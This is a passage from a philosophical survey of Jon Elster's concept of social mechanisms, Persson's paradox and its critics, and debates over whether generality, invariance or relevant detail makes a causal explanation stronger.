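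Elster has a better defence in cases like the gift. He expected that the new law would usually be weak, giving only the direction of a change, and Persson's quotation from him leaves this out. Suppose that in every office small gifts create gratitude and large ones create resentment, and only the threshold between them varies. The staff's threshold is then a local detail that fills in a general weak law, and that law explains their resentment. Elster cannot use this defence where the direction of the effect varies, or where the effect is absent in some cases. If meeting a teacher's standards calms students in one culture and makes no difference in another, no weak law covers both.

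A further defence depends on how researchers identify E. If they only name a place, such as Sri Lanka, the claim looks like a report about that place. If they can say which features of Sri Lanka matter, they can replace the name with a description and claim that the model holds in any economy with those features. This claim is universal, and it could be a law even if Sri Lanka were the only such economy. But researchers can establish that P causes Q in one setting without knowing which features of the setting the relation depends on. For example, a randomised experiment can show whether a treatment worked on its participants without showing which of their characteristics made it work. Persson's argument applies to findings at this stage, before researchers can say which features of E matter.

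Elster might also answer that he meant general triggers, and that finding a local one was never supposed to produce a law. Persson considers this reply and says it makes matters worse, because it confirms that some findings are neither mechanisms nor laws.

The flu planners can predict how Americans will respond to a warning. On Hempel and Oppenheim's view, a successful prediction of this kind would involve a law. The philosopher John Roberts disagrees. He accepts that predictions need reliable information about regularities, causal mechanisms or statistical distributions, but argues that a law of nature involves more than this. If he is right, the planners' success is not evidence that they have found a law.

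In *Mechanisms as Miracle Makers* (2005), the sociologist Zenonas Norkus makes a separate criticism of Elster. He argues that social scientists expect mechanisms to serve several incompatible purposes. Some want robust processes that they can model to help with causal inference from statistics, and others want fragile processes that a historian can recount as a story. Elster wants mechanisms to take the place of a scientific theory of individual behaviour, and Norkus thinks they can do this only as under-specified regularities, which resemble laws with some conditions left out. If so, mechanisms are not an alternative to laws. This criticism would apply even if nobody ever resolved a condition, whereas Persson's concerns what happens when somebody does. Norkus's description also makes Elster's replacement claim easier to understand, since a law with missing conditions should become a proper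 law once researchers supply them. Persson's cases give reason to doubt that this will usually happen, because conditions that complete the regularity in one country may leave it incomplete in another.

### Must Elster call it mere description?

The remaining doubtful premise is that only laws and mechanisms explain. It has some basis in *A plea for mechanisms*, where Elster places mechanisms between laws and mere description, but this does not rule out other kinds of explanation between the two.

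Elster could also appeal to his remarks on the value of tracing causal chains, because researchers who have resolved a mechanism in E may be able to trace one. They might show that pool training made a man confident, that confidence led him to swim far from shore, and that the cold then exhausted him. Few people would call this mere description. But Elster thinks that tracing a chain still relies on laws, so his remarks cover the swimmer only if each step follows a generalisation that holds widely, such as that cold water exhausts people, and only the combination of steps is peculiar to men like him. If the steps hold only in E, Elster still has a causal account that relies on neither laws nor mechanisms.

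Even then, Elster has a reason not to dismiss the account. He grants that it would be better to show why the alcoholic's child drinks rather than abstains, without adding that the answer must also hold for other families. By this standard, resolving a condition improves an explanation even when the result is local, as Persson thinks. The paradox comes from Elster's definition of a mechanism combined with the assumption that his list of explanations is complete, and it conflicts with his own judgement about the case.

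Persson later proposed closing the gap by treating laws as a special case of mechanisms. Elster could make a smaller change by adding local explanations to his list, but he would then have to decide where to rank them. They give more causal detail than mechanisms but cover fewer cases, so their rank depends on how much generality contributes to explanatory power.

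## Replies to Persson: Chuang, Little and Fagan

Persson's article started an exchange that ran into 2013 in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective. Most contributors agreed that he had found a real difficulty but disagreed about its source. The exception was Kimberly Chuang, who denies that the paradox arises at all. This makes her reply the most direct challenge to his argument, though it was not the earliest.

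### Chuang: the mechanism survives

This account of Chuang's *In Defense of Elster's Mechanisms* (2012) relies on the summaries and quotations in Persson and in Fagan (2013), *Social mechanisms and explanatory pluralism*. Chuang distinguishes a mechanism, which is a general causal pattern, from its instances, which are particular causal chains that fit the pattern. For example, good swimmers taking risks because they are overconfident is a mechanism, and the causal chain that led to a man's death in a Swedish lake is an instance of it. Persson's investigators found out how middle-aged white men come to misjudge the danger, but not under what conditions swimmers in general become overconfident. Because some of its conditions are still unknown, the general pattern is still an Elsterian mechanism, and the chain that led to the man's death is still an instance of it.

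If researchers did learn what triggers the pattern and what results from it wherever it occurs, they would have worked out the mechanism, and Chuang says they could then state a causal law. So on her view they never have detailed causal knowledge without a mechanism or a law.

Chuang also finds local detail useful. Fagan reports that Chuang calls it a "descriptive form" of causal explanation and says that a fine-grained explanation may be "more powerfully explanatory" without becoming stronger "in a law-like way". An explanation can therefore improve by covering more cases or by describing one case in more detail.

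Elster's wording gives her some support. He says that mechanisms have "generally unknown" triggers, which may mean only that nobody knows the triggers in general. One solved case would not change that. He also says that the alcoholic's child remains partly opaque until somebody explains why the child was subject to conformism, which suggests that finding the trigger would complete the explanation by conformism rather than remove conformism from it.

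A similar distinction already existed in political science. In *From process to mechanism*, Falleti and Lynch (2008) separate mechanisms as types from mechanisms as examples, and say that the difference affects how researchers gather evidence. For instance, interviews with men who swim in cold lakes are good evidence about those men but much weaker evidence about overconfident swimmers in general.

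### Persson's answer to Chuang

Persson concedes that Chuang is "clearly right" that a general mechanism can survive when researchers resolve one of its instances. But he points out that he could have limited his argument to patterns that occur only in one country, culture or social group. If only Swedes who train in heated pools became overconfident in this way, no wider pattern would remain once researchers had resolved the pattern among them. Chuang could say that the researchers had then resolved the mechanism itself and found a law. Persson would presumably answer that a claim about one group of Swedes is too narrow to be a law. Their disagreement would then be about how general a law must be.

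He prefers the bolder claim that even where the general mechanism survives, it plays no role in explaining the settled case. The first of his two arguments is that uncertainty is essential to Elsterian mechanisms and therefore to their instances. For Elster, a mechanism explains an event when the event falls under it. Nothing relevant about the drowned man is uncertain any longer, so his death does not fall under the mechanism. This argument depends on the assumption that the uncertainty must be present in every instance, and Elster's remarks about the alcoholic's child count against that.

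Persson's other argument is harder to answer. The investigators now have a local version of the old mechanism without its gaps. If they add that good swimmers elsewhere sometimes die in the same way, they don't identify any further cause of the man's death.

It does connect his death with others, and Chuang counts this as an explanatory gain, since philosophers often treat generality as a virtue in explanations. Persson agrees that replacing a general account with a local one may lose something of explanatory importance. He objects that Elster's ranking, which runs from laws through mechanisms to mere description, makes the loss too large. A modest loss of generality would turn a mechanism into a mere description, which explains nothing. This is a good objection to the ranking, but it doesn't apply to Chuang's position, because she allows the local account to explain in a different way.

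### Explaining how and explaining why

Persson also discusses Chuang's suggestion that Elsterian mechanisms explain *how* something happened. She says researchers first establish whether something is causally responsible for a phenomenon, then look for how. They can explain how by showing it is an instance of a general pattern, even if they cannot explain why that pattern occurred.

Persson is not sure that Elster would accept this, but he agrees that the questions of why and how people created the Populist Party can have different answers. A historian might answer the first by citing farmers' debts and the second by describing the meetings at which they organised.

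He then uses the distinction against Elster. Generality may matter in explaining why an event occurred, but it is less clear that it matters in explaining how. Someone asking how a man came to drown will probably prefer a detailed account of men like him to a broad pattern with unknown triggers. If Chuang is right that mechanisms explain how events occur, then the local account, which Elster's list still leaves out, does this better than the mechanism does.

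### Little's realism

The philosopher Daniel Little had replied to Persson earlier in 2012. He agreed that there was a paradox and blamed it on Elster's definition. In *Causal mechanisms and scientific realism*, Little (2012) wrote that mechanisms fill an important gap between covering laws and accounts of particular events, but that writers rarely define them precisely. James Mahoney had listed about 24 definitions in 2001, and Little doubted that the field had settled on one since.

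He thought Elster was wrong to make mechanisms depend on what investigators know. Persson quotes his diagnosis: "It is the relativization of 'mechanism' to 'what we know' that causes the problem." A realist about mechanisms takes them to be ontic. Whatever made the swimmers overconfident was there before anybody studied it, and the investigators have only learned more about it. They can therefore explain the man's death better at t2 than at t1.

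Little held this position before he replied to Persson. In *causal realism for sociology* (2009), he wrote that social causes depend on real mechanisms linking them to their effects. He thought researchers could give a rigorous meaning to, for example, the claim that rail networks change where people live.

Persson agrees with the diagnosis and says that realism also matches how social scientists talk about mechanisms. But he notes that he and Little both favoured realism for other reasons, which might bias them towards this remedy.

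Fagan thinks that realism accords well with scientific practice but sidesteps Elster's main aim, which was to extend the covering-law view to fields with few laws, many causal relations and many unknowns. Elster wanted to show how social scientists can explain an event before they know what triggered it. Knowing that the trigger exists, whether or not they can identify it, does not help them much. A realist could reply that an incomplete description of a real mechanism already explains something, as a biologist's sketch does even when it contains black boxes. That would give Elster most of what he wanted, although the explanation would no longer be a substitute for a covering-law explanation.

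### Does realism close the gap?

Persson makes two statements about realism that seem to conflict. He writes that the gap between mechanisms and laws doesn't depend on an epistemic conception of mechanisms, and that a "similar problem might arise" for ontic ones. But in the next paragraph he writes that shifting to ontic mechanisms "effectively eliminates" the problem.

The gap is distinct from the loss. There is a gap if some causal findings are neither mechanisms nor laws, and a loss if people who could explain an event become unable to do so merely by learning more. The loss requires a definition of mechanisms that refers to people's knowledge, because nothing else changes between t1 and t2. The gap requires only a definition that excludes some local causal relations, which an ontic definition can do.

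Persson's original article quotes an ontic definition that provides an example, although he does not use it for this purpose. Doug McAdam, Sidney Tarrow and Charles Tilly define mechanisms as events that alter relations among certain elements in the same or closely similar ways "over a variety of situations". A causal process that works in only one situation does not satisfy this definition, and would also be too narrow to count as a law. It would therefore fall into the gap regardless of what anybody knew about it.

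Persson is therefore right that ontic mechanisms can leave a gap, but he overstates his case when he says that the shift to them eliminates it. The shift eliminates the gap only if the new definition admits purely local mechanisms, as the minimal definition does. In the original article he wrote more carefully that ontic conceptions are "seldom vulnerable" to the problem, which is consistent with his claim that they can leave a gap.

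If Elster deleted the reference to unknown conditions from his definition, the drowned man's death would remain an instance of a mechanism after the investigators had explained it in detail. But if he kept the words "frequently occurring", a process found only once would still not be a mechanism.

Little soon raised a related difficulty for realists in *Problems with causal mechanisms* (2012). He observes that many definitions of a mechanism require both that A's real properties bring about B and that B regularly follows A. The first condition can hold without the second. Suppose that George catches flu from Alice, but only one in ten people with his degree of exposure falls ill. The exposure caused his illness, but illness does not regularly follow such exposure. On these definitions, George's illness has a real cause but no mechanism, only because of what Little calls "relatively boring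 facts" about how probable the illness was.

Little considers dropping the requirement of regularity, or admitting that some fairly direct causal connections are not mechanisms. He also considers a weaker requirement, that A makes B more probable:

P(B | A) > P(B | not A).

George's case meets it. His probability of illness was 0.1 with the exposure and zero without it, since Little assumes that there is no other way to catch the disease. The disadvantage, as Little says, is that we can no longer infer the effect from the cause. Elster could accept this, because he never claimed that mechanisms allow prediction.

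The weaker requirement does not work well for type B mechanisms, though. Training makes swimmers both more skilled and more confident. If the skill prevents more drownings than the confidence causes, trained swimmers drown less often than untrained ones. Training then does not count as a cause of drowning, even though it has made some swimmers fatally overconfident. To find the effect of confidence, researchers would have to compare equally skilled swimmers who differ in confidence, so the definition would need to specify what to hold constant.

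### Laws as a special case of mechanisms

Persson proposes another remedy, which he says works whether mechanisms are ontic or epistemic. Elster treats mechanisms and laws as separate categories, so a finding can belong to neither. Persson would make laws a special case of mechanisms, in which, for instance, both the triggers and the outcomes are determinate. When investigators resolve a condition, they would then move from an indeterminate mechanism to a determinate one, so they would still have a mechanism and keep the explanation.

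He does not say whether every determinate mechanism is a law. If it is, then "In E, if P, then Q" is a law even when it holds for only one office or one group of students, a result that Persson had already rejected. It is more consistent with his other views to say that a law must be both determinate and general. Mechanisms would then include three sorts of claim:

- indeterminate patterns, such as "The best swimmers drown";
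- determinate relations that hold only locally, such as how Americans respond to a particular flu warning;
- determinate relations that hold generally, which are laws.

The paradox disappears on either reading, since the local finding explains whether it is a law or only a mechanism.

Elster could adopt this scheme and still say that explanation by law is the best kind. But Persson thinks he would have to withdraw his 1998 claim that mechanisms "aren't desirable in themselves, only *faute de mieux*" (for want of something better), because a covering-law explanation would itself be mechanistic. Little had concluded that explanations by social mechanisms are the best anyone should expect in social science. Persson's scheme makes part of this claim true by definition, since an explanation by even a perfect social law would be mechanistic.

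The scheme guarantees that the flu planners have a local explanation after their research, but it does not settle how good that explanation is, or whether it is better than the one they began with.

### Fagan: one kind of explanation or several?

Fagan thinks Chuang and Persson agree about the cases. Both accept that researchers can make progress by generalising or by tracing one causal chain in detail. They disagree about whether Elster can accept the second kind of progress. This depends on whether he is a monist, who thinks all explanation has one basic form, or a pluralist, who thinks it has several.

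Much of what Elster writes sounds monist. He says that to explain an event is to show that it is an instance of a general causal pattern. As Fagan presents his view, the pattern can take either of two forms:

- Law: if conditions C1, C2, … Cn obtain, then *always* E.
- Mechanism: if conditions C1, C2, … Cn obtain, then *sometimes* E.

The words "always" and "sometimes" reflect how much investigators know, but the explanation works the same way in both cases. If this is the only way to explain, Elster's view cannot accommodate a detailed account of a single setting, and Persson's objection succeeds.

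Chuang, however, suggests that Elster also recognises correlational and statistical explanations, although Elster thinks causal ones are better. Fagan cites as further evidence Elster's remark that "knowing the fine grain is intrinsically more satisfactory for the mind". She says that Elster may escape the objection if he is a pluralist in this weak sense, but that Chuang has not shown that he is. The remark doesn't settle the matter either, because a monist could also find the detail more satisfying. Elster thinks that tracing a causal chain relies on less abstract laws, so the detail would bring an event under more of them.

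Fagan recommends pluralism regardless of what Elster believed. She points out that biologists usually use "mechanistic explanation" to mean the detailed, local kind of account. Elster uses "mechanism" for something else, and she compares his project to unsuccessful mid-twentieth-century attempts to extend the covering-law model to biology. Biologists are also used to results that may not generalise, because they often work with model organisms, which may be atypical of other species or heavily engineered for the laboratory. Fagan observes that researchers are often less entitled to generalise as they learn more.

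She looks for common ground in the work of James Woodward, who holds that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. In his theory, causal relations can have exceptions. A relation is more invariant if it holds under a wider range of interventions, and laws are the relations with the widest range. This replaces Elster's gap with a continuum, much as Persson's remedy does.

Fagan argues that this is not enough to remove the paradox. If the only way to improve an explanation is to widen its range of invariance, then adding local detail does not improve it, because the range stays the same. Woodward's theory helps only if fine-grained control is also an aim of explanation. For example, if the flu planners learn which wording makes Americans follow a warning, they learn nothing about people in other countries. But their explanation improves by the standard of control, because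 they can now influence the American response much more precisely.

She is right that breadth alone cannot account for this improvement, but she goes too far in saying that the paradox would otherwise remain "in force". Persson's original complaint was that Elster's account leaves *no* explanation. On Woodward's theory, the planners' finding would still explain something, because the relation between wording and response holds under some interventions. A milder puzzle would remain: researchers could learn more about what they are studying without explaining it any better.

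### Mechanisms in context

An earlier article by the political scientists Falleti and Lynch (2009), *Context and Causal Mechanisms in Political Analysis*, offers an answer to Persson's claim that the general mechanism adds nothing to the explanation of a settled case. It defines mechanisms as portable concepts that explain how a cause contributes to an outcome in a given context. Portable concepts apply in more than one context. One example is belief formation, in which the number of people doing something signals to others that it is worth doing. This can cause a bank run, spread the use of a new drug among doctors or swell a protest movement. Another is boundary control, in which people who dominate part of a larger whole protect it from outsiders. The leaders of an authoritarian province in a democratic country may do this, as may the "barons" of Italian universities.

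Falleti and Lynch accept this part of Elster's definition, that triggers are generally unknown or consequences indeterminate, but they place the indeterminacy "not in the mechanism but in the context". If I is the input, M the mechanism and O the outcome, then the same mechanism can give:

Context A: I → M → O(a)

Context B: I → M → O(b)

They borrow an illustration from the sociologist Ray Pawson. A spark can make gunpowder explode, but only if there is enough powder and the air is not too humid. Finding out how much humidity prevents an explosion helps a person predict when one will happen, but does not change the explanation, which is still combustion.

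Falleti and Lynch wrote before Persson and do not discuss his argument, but their view bears on it. Researchers who resolve a condition in E learn which features of that context matter, so they can replace "In E, if P, then Q" with "In a context like E, P leads to Q through M". This makes the general mechanism part of the local explanation, whereas for Chuang it only survives alongside that explanation. However, M must contribute more than a name. A historian who has traced how depositors copied one another during a bank run may learn little about that run from hearing that doctors copy one another too, though she may learn what to look for in the next run.

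Falleti and Lynch also acknowledge that their own proposal could let a researcher "explain" any outcome by choosing, after the event, whichever features of the context fit. They answer that theory should specify the relevant features in advance. This is sound advice, but a theory may not identify them. The monetarist model that worked for Sri Lanka left out the structural changes that Saini later suspected were important in South Korea.

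The line between mechanism and context is not always clear either. One of their mechanisms is policy drift, in which a policy's effects change because nobody adapts it to new circumstances. Lynch had used it to help explain why some welfare states favour the elderly over children and working-age adults. The effects of social programmes changed as populations aged and labour markets changed. Drift happens only where circumstances and policies change at different speeds, so researchers cannot describe this mechanism first and then add the context.

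### Laws for particular arrangements

Cartwright and colleagues later gave a reason to question Persson's assumption that local findings are not laws. Their 2018 paper describes a mechanism as a stable arrangement of parts that produces regular behaviour when it runs repeatedly without interference. Cartwright calls this a nomological machine. The regular behaviour is a *ceteris paribus* law, which holds as long as the machine works properly. For example, pressing the lever of a working toilet with a full cistern causes a flush, and the arrangement of the parts explains this law. They argue, against many mechanists, that such an explanation is itself "old-fashioned covering-law explanation", because general principles govern the features that the parts have in this arrangement.

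If E contains a stable arrangement of this kind, then "In E, if P, then Q" can be a law about that arrangement. People can identify the arrangement without knowing how it works. They can point to it, as they do with the toilet in their own bathroom, or learn its markers, which are observable features that distinguish systems of this kind from others. This applies to the stage at which Persson's argument seemed strongest, when researchers know that P causes Q in E but not which features of E matter.

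Elster might object that such laws are too easy to find. But one of his own examples of explanation by law is astronomers using the laws of planetary motion to deduce where the planets will be. Cartwright and colleagues count Kepler's laws among the regularities that nomological machines produce. So a law can't be disqualified just because it depends on a particular arrangement. Elster could still say that many stars have planets in similar arrangements, whereas a finding about one office may hold nowhere else.

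He could also doubt that E contains any stable arrangement. A toilet's parts stay in place, but the staff of an office change, and their attitude to gifts may change too. A regularity found in an experiment on this year's staff may therefore not last until next year.

### What changes when researchers resolve a condition

The table compares the positions in the case Persson describes, where researchers resolve a condition in one setting but do not know whether the finding holds elsewhere. Elster's row gives his general claim about triggers. The last two rows are inferences, because those works do not discuss Persson's case.

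| Position | Lost | Kept | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | The mechanism | The ability to explain | A law, usually a weak one |
| Persson, on what Elster's account implies | The mechanism and the explanation | Description and narrative | Causal knowledge that does not explain |
| Chuang | The indeterminacy of one instance | The general mechanism, which still explains | Finer detail, which explains in its own way |
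| Little | Ignorance about the mechanism | The mechanism itself | A better account of it |
| Persson, on his own proposal | Some generality | A mechanistic explanation | Determinate triggers or outcomes |
| Fagan | Often, some entitlement to generalise | More than one way to explain | Detail that allows finer control |
| Falleti and Lynch | Uncertainty about the context | The portable mechanism | Knowledge of which features of the context matter |
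| Cartwright and colleagues | Nothing | Any stable arrangement in the setting | A *ceteris paribus* law, which that arrangement explains |

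## Whether generality makes an explanation stronger

Suppose researchers start with a broad pattern in how people react to gifts and end with a definite finding about one office. Whether they now have a better explanation depends on whether covering more cases is a merit in itself. An invented example helps separate this merit from two others.

### Scope, determinacy and length

An employer gives an expensive present to 1,000 people, 200 in each of five offices, and 600 of them resent it. An Elsterian mechanism covers all 1,000 cases: expensive gifts sometimes cause resentment. But someone who knows only this and the overall total can hardly guess how any one person will react. Information theorists measure such uncertainty in bits. If a proportion *p* of the staff resent the gift, the uncertainty about one of them is

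H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

This is 0 when everyone reacts the same way and 1, its maximum, when the staff split equally. For *p* = 0.6 it is 0.971, so a prediction is little better than a coin toss.

In each of offices A, B and C, 190 of the 200 staff resent the gift, while in each of D and E only 15 do. Researchers who find out what causes the resentment in office A reduce the uncertainty there to 0.286 bits, but their finding covers only a fifth of the cases. If they study all five offices, they cover everybody again, and the average uncertainty is 0.326 bits. Their explanation then needs five clauses, one for each office, and doesn't cover a sixth office.

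The researchers could do better by finding out what A, B and C have in common. Perhaps the staff there cannot return the favour, whereas the staff in D and E can. They could then say that people usually resent expensive gifts they cannot repay and usually don't resent the ones they can. This rule has only two clauses and leaves no more uncertainty than the list of five. It also applies to a sixth office, if somebody can check whether the staff there can repay.

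| Explanation | Cases covered | Average uncertainty | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 1,000 | 0.971 bits | 1 |
| Finding about office A | 200 | 0.286 bits | 1 |
| List of five offices | 1,000 | 0.326 bits | 5 |
| Repayment rule | 1,000 | 0.326 bits | 2 |

The explanations differ in scope, length and determinacy (how little uncertainty they leave about the outcome). None is a covering law, because each office has exceptions. These three measures do not determine explanatory power. If A, B and C happened to have red carpets and D and E blue ones, a rule based on carpet colour would match the repayment rule on all three but explain nothing. Researchers could also remove all the uncertainty by writing a separate clause for each of the 1,000 people, but few would consider the result a better explanation.

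### Cartwright's trade-off

A well-known argument that restricting a claim weakens it comes from the philosophy of physics. Cartwright, in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?* (1983), discusses the law of gravitation, according to which two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. As a description of the force between two charged bodies, she says, this is false, because electricity acts between them too. Between the electrons and protons of an atom, the electric force swamps the gravitational one. Physicists can make the law true by adding the condition that no other forces are at work. But the amended law doesn't help with cases where gravity and electricity both matter, and these are the more interesting ones.

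Cartwright thinks this problem is typical of explanations that combine several simple causes to account for a complex outcome. These explanations depend on each law having the same form whether its cause acts alone or with others. But no single law describes the combined result, which is what actually happens. She concludes that there is "a trade-off here between truth and explanatory power". In a companion essay, *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much*, she argues that saying what is true and explaining it are entirely different functions of a scientific theory.

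Cartwright rejects the reply that both forces exist and add up, so that each law correctly describes its own part of the total. She argues that only the total force is real. A body held still by two equal and opposite forces has not moved several feet to the left and several feet to the right. She admits that intuitions differ about such cases. Her other answer, which matters more for social science, is that physicists have a general rule for adding forces, but most fields have no general rule for combining causes. Fick's law, for example, describes how a substance spreads through a liquid when its concentration is uneven. Uneven temperature can also cause a flow, so physicists have to add a term to the law that covers only this combination of causes.

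Elster's type B mechanisms raise the same difficulty, since an expensive gift may produce both gratitude and resentment, and nobody has a rule for adding them. Cartwright's argument gives researchers a reason to keep the general claim that expensive gifts cause resentment, although it is false of most people in offices D and E, because the claim can help explain mixed reactions. Restricting it to office A would make it more accurate, but researchers could no longer use it elsewhere.

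The restricted claim may still explain office A well. Cartwright grants that the amended law of gravitation explains the force where gravity acts alone. The amended law loses scope, because it no longer helps explain other cases. Her argument therefore counts against a local explanation only if an explanation of one case ought to help with others.

Cartwright later took a different view of such laws. In *Mechanisms, laws and explanation*, she, Pemberton and Wieten call the laws of gravitation and electric force "tendency laws", which state what a cause contributes, not what finally happens. In 1983 she had considered the similar idea that laws describe the powers of bodies, but knew of no account of powers that seemed promising. If the later reading works, a law can be general, true and explanatory at once, at least where a cause makes the same contribution in every combination. Cartwright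 and her colleagues also hold that mechanistic explanations get part of their force from showing that a behaviour was to be expected. The original pattern about gifts does poorly by that standard, since it gives little reason to expect resentment from any particular person.

### Other things being equal

Researchers who want to keep the general claim, instead of restricting it to office A, could say that expensive gifts cause resentment *ceteris paribus* (other things being equal). Philosophers have long worried that such claims are either false or empty. Offices D and E refute the claim if it has no hedge. The hedge may exclude every counterexample, and then the claim would be true whatever anybody discovered. Earman and Roberts, in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (1999), find no persuasive analysis of what would make a hedged law true and no acceptable account of how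 to save it from triviality. They also disagree with Cartwright about her main example, the laws of fundamental physics, which they say need no hedges.

Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, answers that the content of the hedge comes from a mechanism, even if nobody yet knows how that mechanism works. On his account, "*ceteris paribus*, F causes G" means roughly:

When conditions O hold, F brings about G by way of mechanism M.

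M is the mechanism the scientists intend to investigate, and O is everything M needs to succeed. M's enabling conditions must be present, and nothing must interfere with M or reverse its effect. Scientists can make the claim without knowing what O includes, much as people can talk about gold without knowing its atomic number.

Strevens's best example comes from astronomy. In 1912 Henrietta Leavitt described a group of stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud whose brightness rose and fell in a similar way, with the brighter ones taking longer to complete a cycle, though nobody knew why. She conjectured that stars in our own galaxy with the same pattern of variation had the same mechanism, and would show the same relation between brightness and period. Strevens imagines astronomers finding a star that looks like one of these, now called Cepheids, but doesn't fit the relation. It seems at first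 to be a counterexample, but if they later discover that a different mechanism makes it vary, they conclude that Leavitt's hypothesis was never about such stars. He says something like this has happened several times.

On this account, a hedged claim can be false, because M might not have the effect in question. "*Ceteris paribus*, ravens are black" would be false if ravens' natural colouring mechanism made them grey. A harder case is the Phillips curve, a supposed relation in which higher inflation goes with lower unemployment. In the 1970s both rose together. Strevens says a mechanism would produce the relation, but only while people's expectations of inflation stay constant. He denies that a hedge makes the Phillips curve true, because its supporters meant to describe the mechanisms actually driving the post-war Western economies, under which expectations easily changed. This protects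 his account from triviality, but it makes the truth of a hedged claim depend on what its supporters had in mind, which may be unclear.

The same claim can also cover more than one mechanism. Diabetes raises blood sugar, but in type 1 the body cannot produce insulin, and in type 2 its cells cannot use insulin properly. If researchers treated the two as one disease, a hedge in their claim would have no single mechanism to refer to. The claim about gifts could have the same problem if staff in office A feel indebted while staff in office B suspect the employer's motives. The original pattern would then group two mechanisms under one name, and researchers might need local studies to discover that.

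A hedged claim is short and can have wide scope. If true, it has no exceptions among the cases where O holds. But this is useful only to people who can recognise those cases. Someone who cannot tell which offices meet the conditions still has 0.971 bits of uncertainty about each member of staff.

Strevens's account also suggests a way out of Persson's paradox. Before researchers resolve the mechanism, they already claim that expensive gifts cause resentment when O holds. If they then discover that O includes being unable to repay, they keep their original explanation and make part of it explicit. Elster could not say this without changing his definition of a mechanism.

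### Depth as invariance

The accounts so far all allow scope to count as a merit, and Philip Kitcher's theory of explanation makes it central. Kitcher holds that science advances understanding by deriving many facts from the same few patterns of argument, which leaves fewer facts to accept without explanation. On this theory, an explanation is better if it is both wide in scope and short. Kitcher would presumably prefer the repayment rule to the list of five offices, which needs a separate clause for each office.

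Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) argue in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* that generality makes an explanation deeper when the explanation covers more of the ways the system it explains could have been different, not when it covers more systems.

They write an explanatory generalisation as an equation, Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ), where Y is what needs explaining. To explain anything, the equation must correctly predict how Y would change under at least some interventions on the Xs. This is why the rule about carpets fails, since changing the carpets in office D would not make its staff resentful. One of their own examples is

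height of a plant = *a*₁ × water + *a*₂ × fertiliser + error.

The equation explains a little if moderate changes in water and fertiliser have the effects it predicts, even though it is not a law and fails if somebody pours a season's water on the plant on the last day. A theory of the plant's physiology would explain more, because it would still hold where the equation fails. In the terms Fagan borrowed from Woodward, the theory is more invariant.

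Hitchcock and Woodward describe several ways one generalisation can be more invariant than another. They say that perhaps the most fundamental is to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to the time it takes, but it holds only near the Earth's surface. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so they also predict how long the fall would take on Mars, or on Earth if it were heavier.

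Hitchcock and Woodward use two examples to separate depth from scope. In the first, someone joins Galileo's law to a law about gases with the word "and". The joint law covers both falling objects and gases, but it explains a fall no better than Galileo's law does alone. So wider scope is not enough to make an explanation deeper, though Kitcher could reply that merely joining two laws does not unify anything. The second, more telling example compares a neural circuit found in animals as different as snails and humans with one found in only one species of snail. If the generalisations about the two circuits hold under the same interventions, Hitchcock and Woodward see no reason to call the explanation of the common circuit deeper.

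By their standard, the depth of the finding about office A depends on how many questions it answers about what would happen there if, say, the gift were cheaper or came from a colleague. Covering only 200 people does not in itself make it shallow. The original pattern answers hardly any such questions. The list of five offices may not answer many more, since it leaves open whether somebody who moved from A to D would react like their new colleagues. The repayment rule is the deepest of the four because it turns a background condition into a variable. It predicts that the staff of office A would mostly stop resenting such gifts if they could return them.

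A deeper explanation can be less accurate than a shallower one. Hitchcock and Woodward note that a simple equation fitted to plants of one kind may predict their height better than a deeper theory of growth does. The same could happen with the offices. If 198, 190 and 182 staff were resentful in A, B and C, instead of 190 in each, a list with separate clauses for these offices would leave an average of 0.268 bits of uncertainty, and the repayment rule would leave 0.286. The list would be slightly more accurate, but the rule would still be much more informative about possible changes.

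### Which details to leave out

Strevens gives generality another role in his book *Depth* (2008), as a consequence of removing irrelevant detail. He starts with a description of an event's causes that entails the event, then removes or loosens every detail he can while the description still entails it. What remains is what made a difference to the event, and it usually applies to other cases as well. Strevens illustrates this with the Cepheids in his later article. These stars differ in size and composition, and their molecules take different paths, but an explanation of their variation in brightness can leave such differences out and apply to all of them.

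Leaving out a condition can also make a claim imply more. "If people cannot repay an expensive gift, they resent it" implies the same about people in office A who cannot repay, but a claim about office A implies nothing about office B. The original pattern is general in a less useful way, because it omits the repayment condition, which does make a difference, and so can only be stated with "sometimes". Strevens's method therefore supports dropping the name of the office from the local finding once researchers know that the office makes no difference, but it does not support going back to the original pattern.

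Some mechanists seem to want as much detail as possible. Strevens describes Wesley Salmon as treating every causal detail as part of the explanation. Critics have attributed a similar view to Carl Craver, who co-wrote *Thinking About Mechanisms*, but he denies being committed to it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. He accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to omit details. He and Strevens may still disagree about why omission is acceptable. Strevens thinks removing an irrelevant detail improves the explanation itself, whereas if the reasons are only practical, removing it just makes the explanation easier to use.

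A more careful defence of detail is that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that which details are relevant depends on the contrast being explained. Being unable to repay the gift may explain why a member of staff resented it rather than welcomed it, but not why she resented it silently rather than complained, which might depend on how easily the company could dismiss her. On this view, the finding about office A can improve as researchers add relevant detail, even if its scope stays the same or shrinks.

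Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have no adequate rule for choosing which details an explanation should include. She considers why a neuron releases neurotransmitters when exposed to them. The textbook explanation is that molecular channels open in the cell's membrane and ions rush in. She describes three bad explanations that also seem to satisfy the basic mechanistic requirements. The first cites a slight vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the signal but doesn't cause the release. The second divides the neuron into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next. The third describes every atom.

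The four chunks are especially troublesome for mechanists. Craver suggested that scientists should be able to detect genuine parts in several independent ways and manipulate them to change other things, and that these parts should have stable properties and exist under normal conditions. Franklin-Hall argues that quarter-neurons pass these tests, at least on any reading of stability that suits the mechanists. She argues that they also pass Craver's further test, that changing a part can change the behaviour of the whole, and vice versa. Mechanists could say that proper parts are the ones scientists recognise, but she replies that this describes what scientists do without explaining why it is right.

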